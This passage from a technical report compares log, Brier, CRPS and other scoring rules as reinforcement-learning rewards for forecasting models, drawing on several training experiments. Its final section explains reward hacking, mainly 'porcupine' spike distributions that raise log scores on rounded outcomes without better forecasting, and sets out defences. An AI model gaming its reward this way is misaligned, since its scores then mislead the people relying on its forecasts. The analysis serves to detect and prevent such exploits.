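| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| Untrained model | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

Training with any of the five rewards improved the model on every measure of forecasting. As a baseline, always forecasting 28.5%, the share of held-out questions that resolved yes, would give a log score of 0.598 and a Brier score of 0.204. The log-trained model had the best log score and calibration, and the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and ranking. But their Brier scores differed by only 0.0005, while each improved on the untrained model's Brier score by about 0.021, with a 95% interval from about 0.012 to 0.030.

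For the other three rules, training on the rule used for grading did not give the best score. The Brier-trained model did best on the spherical score and on Beta(8,8), and the log-trained model did best on Beta(2,8). The model trained on Beta(8,8) was the worst of the five even when graded on Beta(8,8). Similarly, Landsgesell and colleagues found that training their tabular model on the grading rule did not reliably give the best score.

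Only Beta(8,8) clearly did worse than the other rules. Most of the events did not happen, so good forecasts were often low, and this rule scores forecasts of 5% and 15% almost the same. That probably explains the poor calibration. Similarly, a weighted CRPS that ignores some thresholds would not reward a numeric forecaster for accurate probabilities at those thresholds.

The order of the other four depends on how one samples the forecasts. The Beta(2,8) model had the best Brier score, log score and calibration with a single forecast per question, but the Brier-trained model had the best Brier and log scores with the median of five forecasts. Taking the median also improved the untrained model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the improvement from the best training run.

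### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split each improvement in the Brier score into parts due to changes in bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is the variation in forecasts that tracks outcomes, and noise is the rest of the variation. The figures below are percentages of the untrained model's estimated Brier score, and positive numbers are improvements.

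| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

More than half of the improvement under every rule came from reduced bias. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, so they seem mainly to have learned that most of the events asked about don't happen. Models can learn that under any proper rule, which may be why the scores are so close. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding outcomes alone may encourage models to forecast base rates in some set-ups. The models trained here learned more than a base rate, since they also got better at ranking events by likelihood.

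The rules differ more in the other two parts. The Brier-trained model gained more information, and the log-trained model reduced its noise more. This difference matters to users because averaging several forecasts removes noise but cannot add information the model lacks. Consistent with this, taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.0038 for the Brier-trained model and 0.0026 for the log-trained one.

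The models also wrote answers of very different lengths, although no reward depended on length. The Brier-trained model wrote 2.4 times as much as the log-trained one, so it may have extracted more information because it reasoned for longer. The experiment can't separate the effect of longer reasoning from a direct effect of the scoring rule. The Beta(8,8) model wrote the most but scored the worst of the five, so longer answers did not guarantee better forecasts.

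### Repeating the runs

All of these results come from one training run per rule, and a different random seed would produce a different model. Turtel and colleagues therefore trained three models on the log score and three on the Brier score.

| Measure | Log-trained, three runs | Mean | Brier-trained, three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1651 | 0.1682, 0.1669, 0.1635 | 0.1662 |
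| Log score | 0.510, 0.510, 0.518 | 0.513 | 0.526, 0.527, 0.520 | 0.524 |
| Calibration error | 0.034, 0.031, 0.063 | 0.043 | 0.073, 0.059, 0.065 | 0.066 |

The Brier-trained model's small lead on the Brier score disappears when results are averaged across runs. The two sets of models tie on ranking, and the log-trained models have a slightly better average Brier score, by 0.001. That gap is smaller than the difference between the best and worst runs under a single rule, which is at least 0.003.

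The log-trained models still have the lower average calibration error, although the worst of them is less well calibrated than the best Brier-trained model. The two groups differ most clearly on the log score, where all three log-trained models scored better than all three Brier-trained ones. If the choice of rule made no difference, that would happen one time in twenty.

The differences in information and noise also remained. Compared with the log-trained models, the Brier-trained ones gained 2.5% from information but lost 2.3% to noise and 1.2% to bias. Under the statistical model, each difference has a probability above 99.9%. With only three runs per rule, that confidence applies more to these six models than to the rules in general.

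Turtel and colleagues also note that they tested one base model on one set of news questions and did not tune the training settings separately for each rule. They add that the results might change with a different share of yes answers, especially for the lopsided Beta(2,8), and they do not claim that any rule is best everywhere. Each training run covered at most 6,400 questions (200 steps in batches of 32), less than one pass through the training set, so a rule that improves the model slowly could look worse than it would after a longer run.

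### Log and Brier rewards elsewhere

Mantic trained the same base model on about 10,000 questions and preferred the Brier score as the reward. In its guest post for Thinking Machines, it reports that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, and suggests that the bounded reward may give less noisy updates. The post gives no scores for a log-trained model, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

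Mantic tested the model on questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI bots, using the Baseline scale, which is a rescaled log score (higher is better). Training on the Brier score raised the model's average from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. A forecaster who gave 18.8% on every question, the rate of yes answers in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. On the log scale used in this report, where lower is better, the model's score fell from 0.426 to 0.376.

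Some of the gain may not carry over to new questions. The training questions ran to December 2025 and the test questions came from the second quarter of that year, so the model could have learned something about how 2025 turned out. Without Mantic's research summaries and its tools for building distributions, training added only 3 points instead of 7.

Turtel and colleagues reported no instability with the log reward, possibly because they clipped forecasts at 0.1%. Mantic's system calculates its probability from a mixture of distributions over dates, which can easily give a value far below 0.1%. Without a clip, the log loss on such a forecast could be very large.

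Training on the Brier score isn't smooth either. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a worked example for the company's training service, lists scores on 256 validation questions every 16 steps. GLM-5.3's Brier loss fell from 0.205 to 0.153 over 128 steps, and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B's fell from 0.200 to 0.171. Always forecasting the training set's base rate would give a loss of 0.229. But GLM-5.3's loss dropped from 0.194 to 0.159 between steps 48 and 64 alone. That drop of 0.035 is more than 30 times the average difference between the log-trained and Brier-trained models in the repeated runs, so comparing two rewards at a single checkpoint can mislead.

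*AlphaBet* tested both rewards with and without the division by the standard deviation. Its agent searches a dated news archive and forecasts the same event on several dates. Only 383 of the 1,028 training events are yes/no questions, and the rest have several possible answers. Some answer sets divide a numeric range into bins, but the Brier reward ignores the order of the bins.

The choice of reward mattered much less than the division. Adding the division worsened the log score by 0.49 under the Brier reward and by 0.59 under the log reward. Without it, the Brier-trained agent beat the log-trained one by 0.014 on the Brier score and by 0.027 on the log score (1.515 against 1.542). The repeated runs on GPT-OSS-120B showed the reverse on the log score. The comparison of rewards here is between single runs after 39 steps, and the log reward had the floor that makes it improper. *AlphaBet*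 tests the effect of the division for statistical significance, but not the difference between the rewards.

The number of forecasts per event also mattered more than the choice of reward. *AlphaBet* used several forecast dates per event in its main experiment, with the Brier reward and no division, and cut the Brier score on 230 later events from 0.731 to 0.626. Training on one date per event lowered it only to 0.668. The difference of 0.042 is three times the gap between the scores from the two rewards, though the run with several dates also had almost four times as many forecasting tasks.

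To find out what the agent had learned, the experimenters saved the articles that the trained and untrained agents found and gave both sets to both models. Given the same articles, the trained model's forecasts were better by about 0.06. Every model did slightly better with the trained agent's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. With no articles, the trained model led by 0.035. More than half of its advantage on the same articles could therefore come from better general habits in stating probabilities, which fits the large role of bias in the five-rule experiment.

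### Rewarding a probability instead of an outcome

A developer who knew an event's true probability could reward the model for matching it, which would avoid the noise of scoring against a single outcome. Suppose a team has a 70% chance of winning, and two rollouts give forecasts of 70% and 60%. The 70% forecast's Brier score is better by 0.07 if the team wins and worse by 0.13 if it loses, so it is better by 0.01 on average. Scoring both forecasts against the true 70% gives the same 0.01 advantage every time.

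In Levy's simulation with school maths problems, the copy of the model that learned from right answers finished about four standard deviations ahead of the copies that learned from random outcomes. Those copies finished only about one standard deviation behind the copy rewarded for formatting alone, and two early runs gave opposite results. The simulation is therefore better evidence that known probabilities help than that random outcomes hurt, although the division weakens both conclusions.

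Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, so Levy used Polymarket prices as a substitute. Levy trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 512 questions. The reward was a log score averaged over the market's probabilities. The smallest model improved from 1.66 to 0.42 on this measure, and the largest from 1.00 to 0.41. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored 0.62. Because the market price was both the reward and the test, these results show that the small models could predict the market, but not that they could predict events as well as the market does. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* says that training on market prices instead of outcomes reduces variance but adds bias. Prices are less noisy than outcomes, but a model trained on them also learns the market's mistakes.

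In another experiment, Levy based models' rewards on how questions resolved and let the models look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up forecasting 50% for every question, which Levy attributes to noise. The division can't easily explain this failure, because it usually pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, estimated probabilities from past results and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state, at any point in an American football game, the chance that the team with the ball would win. Rewarding the model with the Brier score against the game's actual result damaged its calibration. They say this happened because a single result is a noisy target and because training on it turned the model's written reasoning into incoherent arguments.

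To fix this, they replaced the actual result with the share of past teams in a similar position that went on to win. To keep training from damaging the model's reasoning, they also either had the model answer directly or excluded the reasoning text from the training update. The model that answered directly then matched the betting market's calibration.

This approach needs many comparable cases, which are available for football but not for most news questions. It also limits what the model can learn, because the reward is based only on historical win rates. A simple statistical table reached the same Brier score as the trained model. For a gasoline price, the equivalent would be scoring the forecast against the distribution of past price changes over the same length of time. That would teach a model a sensible width for its forecasts, but not how to react to this month's news.

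Training on single outcomes doesn't always damage calibration. In the five-rule experiment, the models also reasoned in text and learned from single outcomes, yet their calibration improved under every rule. The football model was much smaller, and it had fewer separate outcomes than plays to learn from, since every play in a game shares one final result. Either difference might explain the failure, but no experiment has isolated them.

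### Comparing the designs

| Source | What the experimenters varied | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | Training algorithm, including the division | No division, with far fewer extreme forecasts |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Five scoring rules | Log and Brier about level, log better calibrated |
| Thinking Machines, with Mantic | Log or Brier reward | Brier, for stability |
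| *AlphaBet* | Log or Brier reward, with and without the division | No division by a wide margin, Brier by a narrow one |
| Levy | Right answers or random outcomes | Right answers |
| Singh and colleagues | Actual results or past win rates, reasoning trained or protected | Past win rates, with reasoning protected |

According to the 2025 paper, the five-rule experiment, Mantic and *AlphaBet*, training with a proper score on single outcomes can improve a model's forecasts when the training program leaves out the division. Their models had from 14 billion to about 120 billion parameters, and the questions came from prediction markets and news articles. *AlphaBet* and the football study suggest that the rest of the training procedure can matter more than the choice between the log and Brier scores.

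The experiments disagree about which of those two is the better reward. The five-rule experiment deserves the most weight because it is the only one that repeated training with both rewards on several seeds. In that experiment, the log score had a modest advantage in calibration. However, the log score was clipped at 0.1%, and few forecasts on those questions need to go that low. The clip would affect much more of a numeric forecast over many narrow bins.

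## Training experiments on numbers

No published experiment appears to compare the CRPS, the log score and interval scores as rewards for training a language model on news-type questions about quantities. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on computer programs, molecules and the weather, where measured answers are plentiful.

### Twelve answers as one forecast

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to read a program's source code or a molecule's text formula and state a single number, such as running time or solubility. The model answers each question 12 times, and the 12 numbers together serve as its predictive distribution. Their method, Distribution-Aware Reward, computes one CRPS for the group and then divides up the credit. A rollout's credit is the amount by which the group's CRPS would get worse without it:

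creditₖ = CRPS(group without rollout k) − CRPS(whole group).

In their example, the true value is 5 and the three answers are 3, 4 and 8. The answers miss by 2 on average, and half the average gap between them (including each answer's zero gap to itself) is 1.11. Subtracting this from 2 gives the group's CRPS, 0.89. Recomputing the CRPS with each answer removed in turn gives the credits.

| Answer removed | Average error of the other two | Allowance for spread | CRPS of the other two | Credit |
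|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.36 |

A squared-error reward would give these answers −4, −1 and −9, and training would discourage the 8. Under leave-one-out credit, the 8 gets as much credit as the 4 because it is the only answer above the true value. The 3 gets little because the 4 is also below the true value and is closer to it.

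The method is less novel than it looks, because leave-one-out credit is proportional to the simple reward for spread described earlier once the training program subtracts the group's average. It has the same shortfall, so with 12 rollouts, even a model that learned the best policy perfectly would produce 90% ranges that contain only 82% of outcomes. Park and colleagues also keep GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it makes the size of the reward independent of the units, but this division can distort the result further.

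The comparison covers two program tasks and three molecular ones. Supervised training here means training the model to reproduce the right number as text.

| Measure | Supervised | Squared-error reward | Distribution-Aware Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU program running time, rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Python program memory, rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
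| Solubility, root mean squared error | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.871 |
| Hydration energy, root mean squared error | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.360 |
| Lipophilicity, root mean squared error | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.776 |
| Gap between 90% and actual coverage, all five tasks | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

The new reward gave the most accurate answers on every task, though the gain on solubility is too small to mean much. The coverage result is weaker than it looks, because Park and colleagues rescaled every method's spread after training and before measuring coverage. A calibrated forecaster's standard deviation should roughly match its root mean squared error. Before rescaling, the standard deviation was 0.128 and the error 0.776 for lipophilicity, and 0.311 and 2.360 for hydration energy. The spreads seem to be larger where the errors are larger, which is useful, but they are several times too small without rescaling.

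On GPU programs, the supervised model had the better CRPS, 0.307 against 0.339. The paper attributes this to narrow forecasts on a few hard cases, and finds that the order reverses if the worst 2% are left out. The problem may extend beyond those cases, because the 12 answers fell on both sides of the true running time in only 53.6% of examples. Twelve independent draws from a calibrated distribution would do so 85% of the time (11 times in 13).

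One likely cause is that each program or molecule has one fixed answer, which the model sees repeatedly. A full run of 300 steps with 256 examples each goes through the 6,000 training programs about 13 times. As the model learns the training answers, the CRPS rewards it for certainty, and that certainty doesn't carry over to new programs.

The squared-error reward reduced the spread of the answers much more than the new reward did, as theory predicts. On the memory task, the standard deviation of the answers was 2,070 bytes after supervised training, 303 bytes under the new reward, and 0.002 bytes under the squared-error reward.

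The paper also comes closest to directly testing the log score against the CRPS as a reward for a language model's numerical predictions. When the researchers kept leave-one-out credit but replaced the CRPS with a log score, accuracy fell slightly on all five tasks. For example, the rank correlation for GPU programs fell from 0.66 to 0.63, and the error on hydration energy rose from 2.360 to 2.368. The paper reports only accuracy for this comparison, so it doesn't show which rule gave better distributions.

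A separate test compared the log score, the CRPS and the pinball loss for training small prediction networks attached to the language model. The log score gave the best accuracy on two tasks and the CRPS on two others. On GPU programs, the CRPS and the pinball loss tied, just ahead of the log score.

Adding a log-score term can also stop a squared-error loss from driving the predicted variance to zero. Frion, Drumetz and colleagues (2026) added one for this reason in *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting*, where they trained a model partly on the squared error of its sampled predictions. The model had the best CRPS on two of six standard datasets and the second best on the other four.

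But the mixture is no longer proper. If the truth is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the two terms have equal weight, stating a standard deviation of 0.71 minimizes the combined loss. This incentive to make forecasts too narrow may have contributed to the overconfidence that Frion and colleagues observed on solar power data.

### Brier against CRPS over ordered bins

*GPU Forecasters* tests whether a reward should account for the order of its eight speedup bins. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B three times. One run gave a point only for naming the right bin, and the other two added either a Brier term or a CRPS term to that point. With either term added, the model still has an incentive to forecast honestly, because the honest forecast also identifies the best bin to name.

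The experimenters tested the models on 480 programs from six tasks. "Speedup found" is the share of the best available speedup an engineer would get by running only the programs the model ranked highest. The figures are changes from the untrained model, which had a calibration error of 0.441, found 82.9% of the speedup, and had a forecast error of 0.643.

| Reward | Calibration error | Speedup found, percentage points (higher is better) | Error of the named bin |
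|---|---|---|---|
| Right bin only | −0.031 | −1.29 | +0.118 |
| Right bin plus CRPS | −0.025 | −1.05 | +0.100 |
| Right bin plus Brier | −0.106 | +2.06 | +0.130 |

The Brier reward did best on calibration and ranking, and the CRPS reward increased the size of the errors least. The paper calls the ranking result unexpected, since the CRPS gives credit for forecasts close to the true value.

A likely explanation is the difference in scale between the two terms. If a forecast divides its probability between the right bin and the one next to it, the CRPS term is exactly one-seventh of the Brier term, because the formula divides by the seven boundaries between bins. Differences that small hardly matter when naming the right bin earns a full point, and the CRPS run looks much like the right-bin-only run on all three measures. So the experiment may be better evidence about how to weight a mixed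 reward than about which rule is better. A fairer test would scale the two terms to vary equally, or drop the point for the right bin.

The ranking result is also noisy. The untrained model's speedup had a standard deviation of 3.85 points across three repeats, larger than the gap between any two rewards. The calibration gain is much larger than the noise from repeated sampling, but it applies only to the probability of the most likely bin. Even after Brier training, the calibration error was about 0.34, so the probabilities were still far from usable as stated.

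They were still useful for deciding what to measure. In a real search, the Brier-trained model chose which quarter of the candidate programs to run. With the same number of GPU measurements, this search found faster programs than an ordinary search on three of the six tasks, tied on one, and did 5% and 7% worse on the other two.

### When log-score training wins on the CRPS

The cleanest comparison of the log score and the CRPS, by Yan and colleagues, doesn't use reinforcement learning. They had a language model write each number as four digits, which allows 10,000 possible values. The model gives probabilities for the first digit, then for the second given the first, and so on. The probability of the full number is the product of its digits' probabilities, so its log loss is the sum of the digits' log losses. The training program can read the probabilities directly, so it needs no rollouts.

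The same digits give the cumulative probabilities that the CRPS needs. With three digits, for example, the probability of a value of at most 437 is

P(first digit 0–3) + P(first digit 4, second 0–2) + P(first two digits 43, third 0–7).

This takes one pass through the model for each threshold, and the full CRPS needs 9,999 thresholds. The program therefore picks two at random for each example, one from each half of the range. On average this gives the same training signal as the full CRPS, with added noise.

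The test used 8,000 synthetic training examples from a known two-peaked distribution. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B three times with each loss and kept the version of each model that had the best CRPS on validation data. A third method used the log loss on yes/no questions of the form "is the value at most x?" at two random thresholds.

| Training loss | Test CRPS | Avoidable part of the CRPS | Log score |
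|---|---|---|---|
| Log score on the whole number | 0.2165 | 0.0034 | 7.84 |
| CRPS at two random thresholds | 0.2197 | 0.0058 | 8.16 |
| Log loss at two random thresholds | 0.2219 | 0.0069 | 8.18 |

The model trained on the log score did better than the model trained on the CRPS, even when both were graded by the CRPS. The gap was only 1.5% because most of the CRPS comes from randomness that no forecaster could remove. The experimenters knew the true distribution, so they could also measure the avoidable loss, which was 70% larger for the CRPS-trained model.

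The winning method seems to have done better because it learns from all four digits of every answer, while the other two learn from two yes/no questions about it. The logarithm is probably not the reason, since the third method also uses one and did worse than the CRPS. The winning method also learned faster, with its best versions coming after about 800 updates, while the CRPS-trained model's came after about 2,000 of the 2,250 allowed. Sampling more thresholds might therefore close much of the gap.

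As in the tabular experiments of Landsgesell and his co-authors, training on the grading rule did not give the best grade. This is good evidence for using the log score when a program can read the model's probabilities directly, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning on written forecasts. In that setting, either rule gives each rollout a single number, so the log score no longer supplies more detail.

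### Learning from rounded and unfinished answers

The digit method is mainly meant for training on incomplete answers. A measurement reported as 1.2 could be anything from 1.15 to 1.25, and a program stopped at a time limit would have taken longer than the limit. Yan and colleagues set the loss to minus the logarithm of the total probability of all values consistent with the incomplete answer. If an answer is known only to be between 440 and 449, the loss trains the first two digits but not the third. For a program stopped at its time limit, the loss is the censored log score.

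Developers more often discard incomplete answers or replace them with a plausible exact value. In the synthetic test, the researchers made about 90% of the training answers incomplete. The avoidable CRPS was 0.0070 with the exact treatment, 0.0159 when they discarded the incomplete answers, and 0.0292 when they filled in values such as the midpoint. Filling in did worst because the model learned to put its probability on the filled-in values. Even when every training answer was incomplete, the exact treatment reached 0.0068, compared with 0.0038 for a model given every answer in full.

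The gains were smaller on real data. The researchers used running times of GPU programs, with artificial time limits that cut off 45% of the training examples. In tests on complete running times, models trained with the exact treatment had a CRPS 6.8% lower than models trained after discarding the unfinished runs. The exact treatment also improved the Brier score for whether a program would exceed a fixed limit, from 0.155 to 0.128.

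The third test used laboratory measurements of whether drugs interfere with a protein in the heart. About 30% of the training reports gave only a bound. Over all test reports, the model trained with the exact treatment had a log score of 4.68 (lower is better), against 5.08 for the model that discarded bounds. On test reports that gave an exact value, the model that discarded bounds was slightly better, at 6.79 against 6.86. It had trained only on reports of that type, so a test restricted to them favors it.

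A developer could use this loss for dates. If an event is still pending, the developer would train the model on the total probability it gives to all dates after today. As with censored scores, the cut-off must carry no extra information about the answer.

### Why weather models train on the CRPS

Weather forecasters have by far the most experience training models on the CRPS. Two prominent models trained this way are AIFS-CRPS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and Google DeepMind's FGN. Both are neural networks that turn the current weather plus random noise into a map of future weather. New noise gives a different map, and a set of these maps forms the ensemble.

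The CRPS suits this design because it needs only samples, whereas a log score would require a density over an enormous number of variables. Squared error is easy to compute, but it rewards predicting the average of all plausible maps, which blurs storms and fronts. With the CRPS, the training program can also calculate directly how a small change to each map would change the loss, so developers don't need reinforcement learning, which relies on noisy trial and error.

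The scoring rule's weakness is that it normally grades each variable at each place separately. An ensemble could have the right distribution of temperatures in both Paris and nearby Versailles even if its individual maps put a heatwave in one and frost in the other. FGN reduces this risk by using each random draw to perturb the whole network, so nearby places on a map change together.

Each additional map takes computing time, so developers train with small ensembles, for which the ordinary CRPS gives too little credit for spread. The fair CRPS corrects this on average, but with two members it is zero whenever the outcome falls between them, which means it can leave an obviously bad ensemble uncorrected. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, forecasts of 19 and 21 have a loss of zero, and so do forecasts of 0 and 40, so that update does not pull the second pair closer together. A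 model that produces very wide forecasts still has a worse loss on average, because its two draws often fall on the same side of the outcome, and the training signal has to come from those cases.

AIFS-CRPS therefore uses the "almost fair" CRPS, which mixes in a little of the ordinary version:

almost fair CRPS = α × fair CRPS + (1 − α) × ordinary CRPS.

Suppose α is 0.95. The pair at 19 and 21 now has a loss of 0.025 and the pair at 0 and 40 has a loss of 0.5, so every update favors the sensible pair. The bias towards narrow forecasts is small. With two members, the best achievable 90% ranges would contain about 88% of outcomes, and the bias shrinks as the ensemble grows. That bias seems worth accepting in a training loss, but the fair version is better for grading, which doesn't need a gradient.

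### Tuning a weather model made of tokens

Most weather networks output continuous values, but WeatherCraft predicts discrete tokens, more like a language model. This makes it a better guide to how CRPS training might combine with standard language-model methods. In *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compressed each day's global weather into 37,800 tokens. They first trained the network to predict the next day's tokens, using the log loss on data from 1979 to 2018. They then tuned it on the two-member fair CRPS, first for one-day forecasts (500 updates) and then for two-day forecasts (625 updates).

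The table gives the fair CRPS for eight-member ensembles over 1,081 starting dates, averaged over 69 weather variables in standardized units. GenCast is an earlier model that builds each forecast by removing noise in many steps.

| Model | 1 day ahead | 5 days ahead | 15 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherCraft, log loss only | 0.0602 | 0.1526 | 0.2476 |
| After one-day CRPS tuning | 0.0582 | 0.1457 | 0.2436 |
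| After two-day CRPS tuning | 0.0584 | 0.1441 | 0.2421 |
| GenCast | 0.0510 | 0.1347 | 0.2400 |

CRPS tuning lowered the loss by 3% for forecasts one day ahead, 6% at five days and 2% at fifteen, even though the tuning never went beyond two days.

This seems to conflict with the result of Yan and colleagues, where the log score was enough, but the difference may be due to the tokens. Digits spell out the quantity itself, so a model with the right digit probabilities has the right distribution. WeatherCraft's tokens are a compressed code, and its log loss penalizes a wrong token regardless of how much it changes the weather map. The CRPS compares the decoded maps with the real weather, so it can correct errors that matter for temperature or wind. Some of the gain could also come from the extra training, because the tuned model was compared with the model before tuning, not with one trained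 on the log loss for equally long.

GenCast still had a better CRPS at all of these ranges, even though it wasn't trained on the CRPS, but it took 18 times as long to run. The model design mattered at least as much as the tuning loss.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues used GRPO to reward forecasts of extreme events. The reward was the critical success index, which is the number of correctly forecast events divided by the number of events the model either forecast or missed. For land temperatures, an event was an extreme that lasted at least three days. For the sea, they fed the forecast weather into a fixed ocean model and checked the resulting sea temperatures for extremes. They needed reinforcement learning because neither version of the reward has a usable gradient.

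The gains were small. Over 128 test dates, the average index for the sea rose from 0.556 to 0.560, which closed 7.4% of the gap between using forecast weather and using the actual weather. The index for land rose by 0.0055. Standard GRPO achieved less than half of each gain. The version of GRPO that produced these gains made rollouts share their first days and then branch, so that it could compare different continuations of the same forecast and credit the days that made the difference.

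The critical success index is not a proper score. When the index is about 0.56, including an event in a forecast raises the expected index if the event's probability exceeds 36%. A model that fully exploited this would put such an event in every member of the ensemble, so it would forecast a heatwave with a 40% chance as certain. A penalty for moving far from the original model limits this distortion. But the main event results include only the index, so they don't show what happened to the ensemble's probabilities. Anyone who rewards a forecaster for catching rare events should also check its CRPS or log score.

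### From measured quantities to news questions

Published work on news doesn't compare scoring rules for numeric forecasts. For real events, Turtel and colleagues, Levy, Mantic and *AlphaBet* all used rewards that score yes/no probabilities or unordered answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on large numbers of questions generated from daily news, with open-ended answers instead of a fixed list of options. The same process could presumably generate numeric questions too, but the training method doesn't include a reward for numeric distributions.

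One day of WeatherCraft's data contains about 2 million numbers (69 variables at 28,800 places). Although these numbers are strongly correlated, they provide far more feedback than the single outcome of a news question. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* also points out that rewards from real events are sparse and arrive late.

Suppose a model's forecasts are normal distributions with the correct centre, and only their width may be wrong. If one version's forecasts are half as wide as they should be, the correct version's lead on the CRPS reaches twice the lead's standard error after about 32 independent questions. If the width is off by only 20%, it takes more than 200. These figures suggest that several thousand questions are enough to correct general overconfidence, but probably not enough to learn separate widths for oil prices, election margins and vaccine approvals,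 unless the model can apply what it learns about one subject to others.

Chance also limits forecasts of news more than predictions about molecules. A molecule's solubility is fixed, so a better model should give narrower forecasts, ultimately down to the precision of the measurement. Next month's gasoline price can't be fully predicted from today's information, however skilled the forecaster. This difference matters most when training repeats the same questions several times. The model may memorize answers in either case, but with news those answers partly reflect chance, and any proper score would reward the model for stating them with certainty. The five-rule experiment avoided this by using each question at most once.

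Weather forecasters can also easily put variables with different units on a common scale by dividing each one by its historical standard deviation. The number of signatories to a new treaty has no such history, so developers using the CRPS would need another scale, such as the width of a simple baseline forecast.

Most of the experiments on numbers trained models to answer directly, so they also provide little evidence about models that write out their reasoning first. When Park and colleagues let their model reason before predicting solubility, its error after training was 1.01, compared with 0.73 without reasoning. But they tested one small model on one task, where reasoning may have been of little use. News questions usually require a model to combine several pieces of evidence, so this result is weak evidence against using reasoning for them.

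The digit method might combine well with it. The model could reason in text, and the training program could then read its complete distribution from the digit probabilities of the final answer. Each rollout would get an exact log score or CRPS, and the program wouldn't need to estimate a distribution from the whole group or have the model write out quantiles. Nobody seems to have tried this on news questions. It would let researchers compare the log score and CRPS with everything else held constant.

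For now, the findings most likely to carry over are those with a mathematical explanation, such as the loss of spread under a squared-error reward. The small differences in accuracy between log-score and CRPS training have no such explanation and could easily reverse on questions where data are scarce and some outcomes are far from anything in the training set.

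## Ways to gain reward without forecasting better

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better at the task the reward was meant to measure. A proper scoring rule prevents one form of reward hacking, misstating a probability. That protection assumes that the grader records outcomes in the form the rule expects, and that the forecaster can't choose which event counts, see the outcome or influence it. Most known exploits break one of these assumptions.

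### Spikes on the values that can be reported

The log score for a density assumes the outcome can be any number, but official figures are rounded. Suppose an agency reports a price in whole cents. A forecaster can take a smooth forecast and squeeze the probability around each whole cent into a spike one ten-thousandth of a cent wide. Every reportable price keeps the same probability, but the density there is 10,000 times as high, so the log loss falls by ln 10,000, or about 9.2, whatever the price turns out to be. Making a normal forecast half as wide as it should be raises the log loss by only 0.81 on average.

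The log score is still proper. A rounded price has no true density, so a narrower spike always scores better and no forecast is best. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes the same problem with digital images, whose pixels take whole values from 0 to 255. A model that assigns densities to such images can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood, even on images it wasn't trained on.

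Adding the spikes gains almost nothing under the CRPS. They move each bit of probability by at most half a cent, which can change the loss by at most one cent. If the smooth forecast is a correct normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cents, the average gain is about 0.002 cents, out of an expected loss of 5.6 cents. The pinball loss for any quantile changes by at most half a cent.

Spikes could outweigh everything else in training on the log score. If one rollout in a group of eight used them, its advantage would rise by about 8.1 and the other seven rollouts' advantages would each fall by about 1.2, however good their forecasts were.

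Metaculus reports that some bot makers used this trick in the spring 2026 bot tournament by putting all their probability on whole numbers, which it calls a "porcupine distribution". One affected question was how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, with a range of 0 to 150. Metaculus stores such a forecast as 200 bins, each 0.75 aircraft wide here, so about a quarter of the bins contain no whole number. Moving their probability to the other bins improves the log score by ln(4/3), or 0.29. That adds about 14 points to the bot's Metaculus Peer score on the question, compared with the winning bot's average of 19 points a question. With a range of 0 to 20, the gain could reach 115 points.

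The bots' developers added these spikes, which shows that the incentive matters in practice, but not that a model would discover the trick during training.

A spike can also reflect what a forecaster believes. A forecaster who thinks a central bank will probably leave its interest rate unchanged should put most of its probability on exactly the current rate. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a contest to forecast deaths in armed conflicts, had many outcomes of exactly zero, so a good forecast often needed a spike there. Such a spike changes the probabilities of the reportable values and loses reward if the outcome is something else, whereas the exploit leaves those probabilities unchanged.

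The most direct defence is therefore to score the probability that the forecast gave to the reported value, instead of the density there. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020), a study of inflation forecasts, defines its log score using the probability of the bin that contains the outcome. Metaculus also scores probabilities for its "discrete" questions, a type designed for up to 200 possible outcomes. It converted the Airbus question to this type after reviewing it.

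Another defence is to add random noise to the outcome before scoring. If the reported price is y cents and the noise u is uniform between −½ and ½, then for any forecast density f,

average of ln f(y + u) ≤ ln(the probability f gives to the whole cent around y).

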